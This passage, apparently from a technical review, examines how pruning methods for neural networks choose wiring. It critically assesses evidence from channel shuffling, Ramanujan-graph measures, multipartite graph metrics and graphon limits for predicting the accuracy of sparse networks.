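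The effect is larger in a language model. *SHUFFLESPARSE* (2025) pruned a trained Qwen-2.5 model with 3 billion weights, keeping two of every four neighbouring weights. Reordering the channels changes which weights are grouped together, and so which are kept, but not how many. Average accuracy on a set of tasks was 39.92% with the original order, 31.96% with a random order and 44.53% with an order learned for this pruning. The 12.6-point range shows that the choice of weights matters when pruning a trained model. It is weaker evidence about wiring in a network trained from scratch.

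Shuffling also changes how many connections each neuron has. Synflow tends to remove whole neurons, because once a neuron loses inputs, its outgoing connections lie on fewer paths and score lower in the next round. In VGG-16, Synflow removed 52% of the channels, compared with 11% for SNIP. Shuffling reduced Synflow's figure to 0%, and in two of the ResNets it raised Synflow's accuracy at the highest sparsities.

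Milder differences in how many connections each neuron has seem to matter less. *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks* (2026) spread a fixed number of connections over the neurons in four patterns. On MNIST, the accuracy of all four was within 0.2 points of random wiring up to 98% sparsity. Only an extreme pattern, with most connections on about 100 neurons, lost as much as 0.7 points. MNIST is an easy task, so harder tasks might show larger differences.

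*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks wired like a real brain circuit, warns that such details can create false effects of wiring. Comparing one of these networks with a random graph can mislead if the random graph starts from weights adapted to the brain's wiring, or if its neurons have different numbers of connections than those in the brain-wired network. The paper recommends rewiring that preserves each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. The layerwise shuffling tests above don't do this, so a drop in accuracy after shuffling could come from changing the number of connections per neuron or from changing which neurons are connected.

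### Ramanujan graphs

Some researchers have looked for a graph measure that finds the best sparse network without training. One idea is that a good layer should have few connections but still let information spread quickly. To test this, treat the layer as a graph with a node for each input, a node for each output and a link for every remaining weight. If every node has d links, the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix (the table that records which nodes are linked) is d. The next one in size, μ̂, is small when the graph is well mixed. Leaving out the matching negative eigenvalue that such two-sided graphs always have, the graph is a Ramanujan graph if

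μ̂ ≤ 2√(d − 1).

The difference of bound, Δr = 2√(d − 1) − μ̂, measures the margin by which a layer meets the condition. Both layers in the table have 6 inputs, 6 outputs and 18 of 36 possible weights, so d is 3 and the bound is 2.83.

| Wiring | μ̂ | Δr |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate halves, each fully connected | 3 | −0.17 |
| Output i takes inputs i, i + 1 and i + 3 (wrapping round after 6) | 1.73 | 1.10 |

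Both layers have the same density, but information can't cross between the halves in the first one.

*A Study on the Ramanujan Graph Property of Winning Lottery Tickets* (2022) reported that accuracy starts to fall when many layers of a pruned network lose the Ramanujan property. But accuracy and Δr both rise with the number of weights. *Revisiting Pruning at Initialization through the Lens of Ramanujan Graph* (Hoang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested five pruning methods on ResNet-34 and VGG-16, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found no clear link between Δr and the ranking of methods at the same sparsity.

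They blame uneven layers, where some nodes have many more links than others, because these make the bound too strict. Their replacement, IMDB (iterative mean difference of bound), averages the difference of bound over parts of the layer in which all input nodes have the same number of links. They report that IMDB follows the ranking of methods at high sparsity, but less well as density rises. They support this with plots and give no correlation coefficient.

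*Don't Just Prune by Magnitude! Your Mask Topology is Another Secret Weapon*, a follow-up by Hoang, Kundu and colleagues, reported much higher correlations. They used dynamic sparse training, which repeatedly removes small weights and adds random new connections as the network learns. They saved the pattern of connections every 1,500 steps, trained each saved network and compared its accuracy with several measures, all at 99% sparsity. One was the weighted spectral gap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of the network's graph when each link is weighted by the size of its weight. Another combined four graph measures per layer into the distance that a network had moved from its starting point.

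| Pearson correlation with accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Δr | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Weighted spectral gap | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Combined measure | 0.99 | 0.97 |

These correlations hold within one sparsity level. But the correlation for Δr is negative, so networks whose layers were better connected by this measure tended to be less accurate, contrary to the earlier belief. The samples also come from successive points in training, and later ones were more accurate. Any quantity that changes steadily during training would correlate strongly with accuracy, even if it had no effect on it.

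Using the combined measure to select networks is a better test of it. Hoang, Kundu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates with each pruning method and kept those that scored well on the measure. On CIFAR-100, the average gain over the ordinary method was 0.15 to 0.29 points for ResNet-18 and 0.35 to 1.76 points for ResNet-34. These gains are small for a measure with a correlation of 0.99.

Cunegatti and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the Ramanujan measures mostly reflect layer density. Across the layers of a network, Δr and IMDB almost always had a Pearson correlation above 0.9 with density. Density is far easier to compute, and its average over the layers can differ between networks with the same number of weights. In the two-layer example, this average is 5% for uniform pruning and 27% when the small layer keeps 5,000 weights.

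*Sparse Neural Architectures via Deterministic Ramanujan Graphs* adds that choosing random graphs by their spectral gap often favours networks that are sensitive to new starting weights. It instead builds Ramanujan graphs directly. The abstract of *Sparse Network Initialization Using Deterministic Ramanujan Graphs*, from the same line of work, reports accuracy comparable to that of dense networks. That would show that such wiring works, but not that the Ramanujan property predicts which of two sparse networks is more accurate.

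### Multipartite graphs

Cunegatti and colleagues propose a graph of the whole network, with a node for every value in every feature map. Each kept kernel weight becomes one link for each position where the network uses it. A 2×2 kernel on a 3×3 map fits in four positions, so each weight adds four links. The number of links in a convolutional layer therefore equals its number of multiply-adds, which ordinary layer graphs don't record. The output nodes of one layer are also the input nodes of the next, so the graph can show dead ends that span several layers.

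They computed 16 measures on this graph, including the number of nodes without incoming or outgoing links, the average number of neighbours within one and two steps, the number of separate components and two eigenvalue measures. They then fitted linear models to predict the accuracy drop, the share of its original accuracy that a network loses through pruning. The table gives the adjusted R², which includes a penalty for using more predictors, on networks held out from the fit.

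| Sparsity | Layer graphs, by kernel weight | Layer graphs, by channel | Multipartite graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 98% | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

The multipartite measures explain over half of the variation at almost every sparsity. But each row pools four starting networks, and Conv-6 has over eight times as many weights as ResNet-20, so some of the R² may come from differences between the starting networks. The typical error at 95% sparsity is 0.091. For Wide-ResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-100, that is about 6.8 points, which is larger than the 4.2-point difference between the best and worst methods.

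Sparsity also affects which measures are most useful. The number of neighbours matters more when many weights remain, and dead ends and separate components matter more when few do. Cunegatti and colleagues therefore combined all 16 measures into one weighted score and used it to rank the seven pruning methods for each starting network, dataset and sparsity. This test does compare networks with the same number of weights. The table shows how well several rankings agree with the true ranking by accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts the top places more heavily.

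| Starting network | Average layer density | IMDB | Weighted spectral gap | Combined multipartite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-6 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

The combined score is clearly ahead on the two narrow ResNets but behind plain density on Conv-6. Its weights appear to have been fitted on the same 1,260 networks that it ranks, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. Cunegatti and colleagues studied only convolutional networks pruned before training.

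*The Graphon Limit Hypothesis* (2025) found that as networks become very wide, the connections chosen by SNIP, GraSP and Synflow each settle into a characteristic pattern, while random pruning gives an even one. *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* (2026) uses these patterns in a bound on how well a network generalises. For networks with 4,096 neurons per layer, the bound was better for SNIP's pattern than for an even one when 20% or 40% of the weights remained, and the two bounds were close when 70% or more remained. The bound doesn't measure accuracy, though, and shuffling, which evens out SNIP's pattern, didn't lower accuracy in the convolutional networks that Frankle and colleagues tested.
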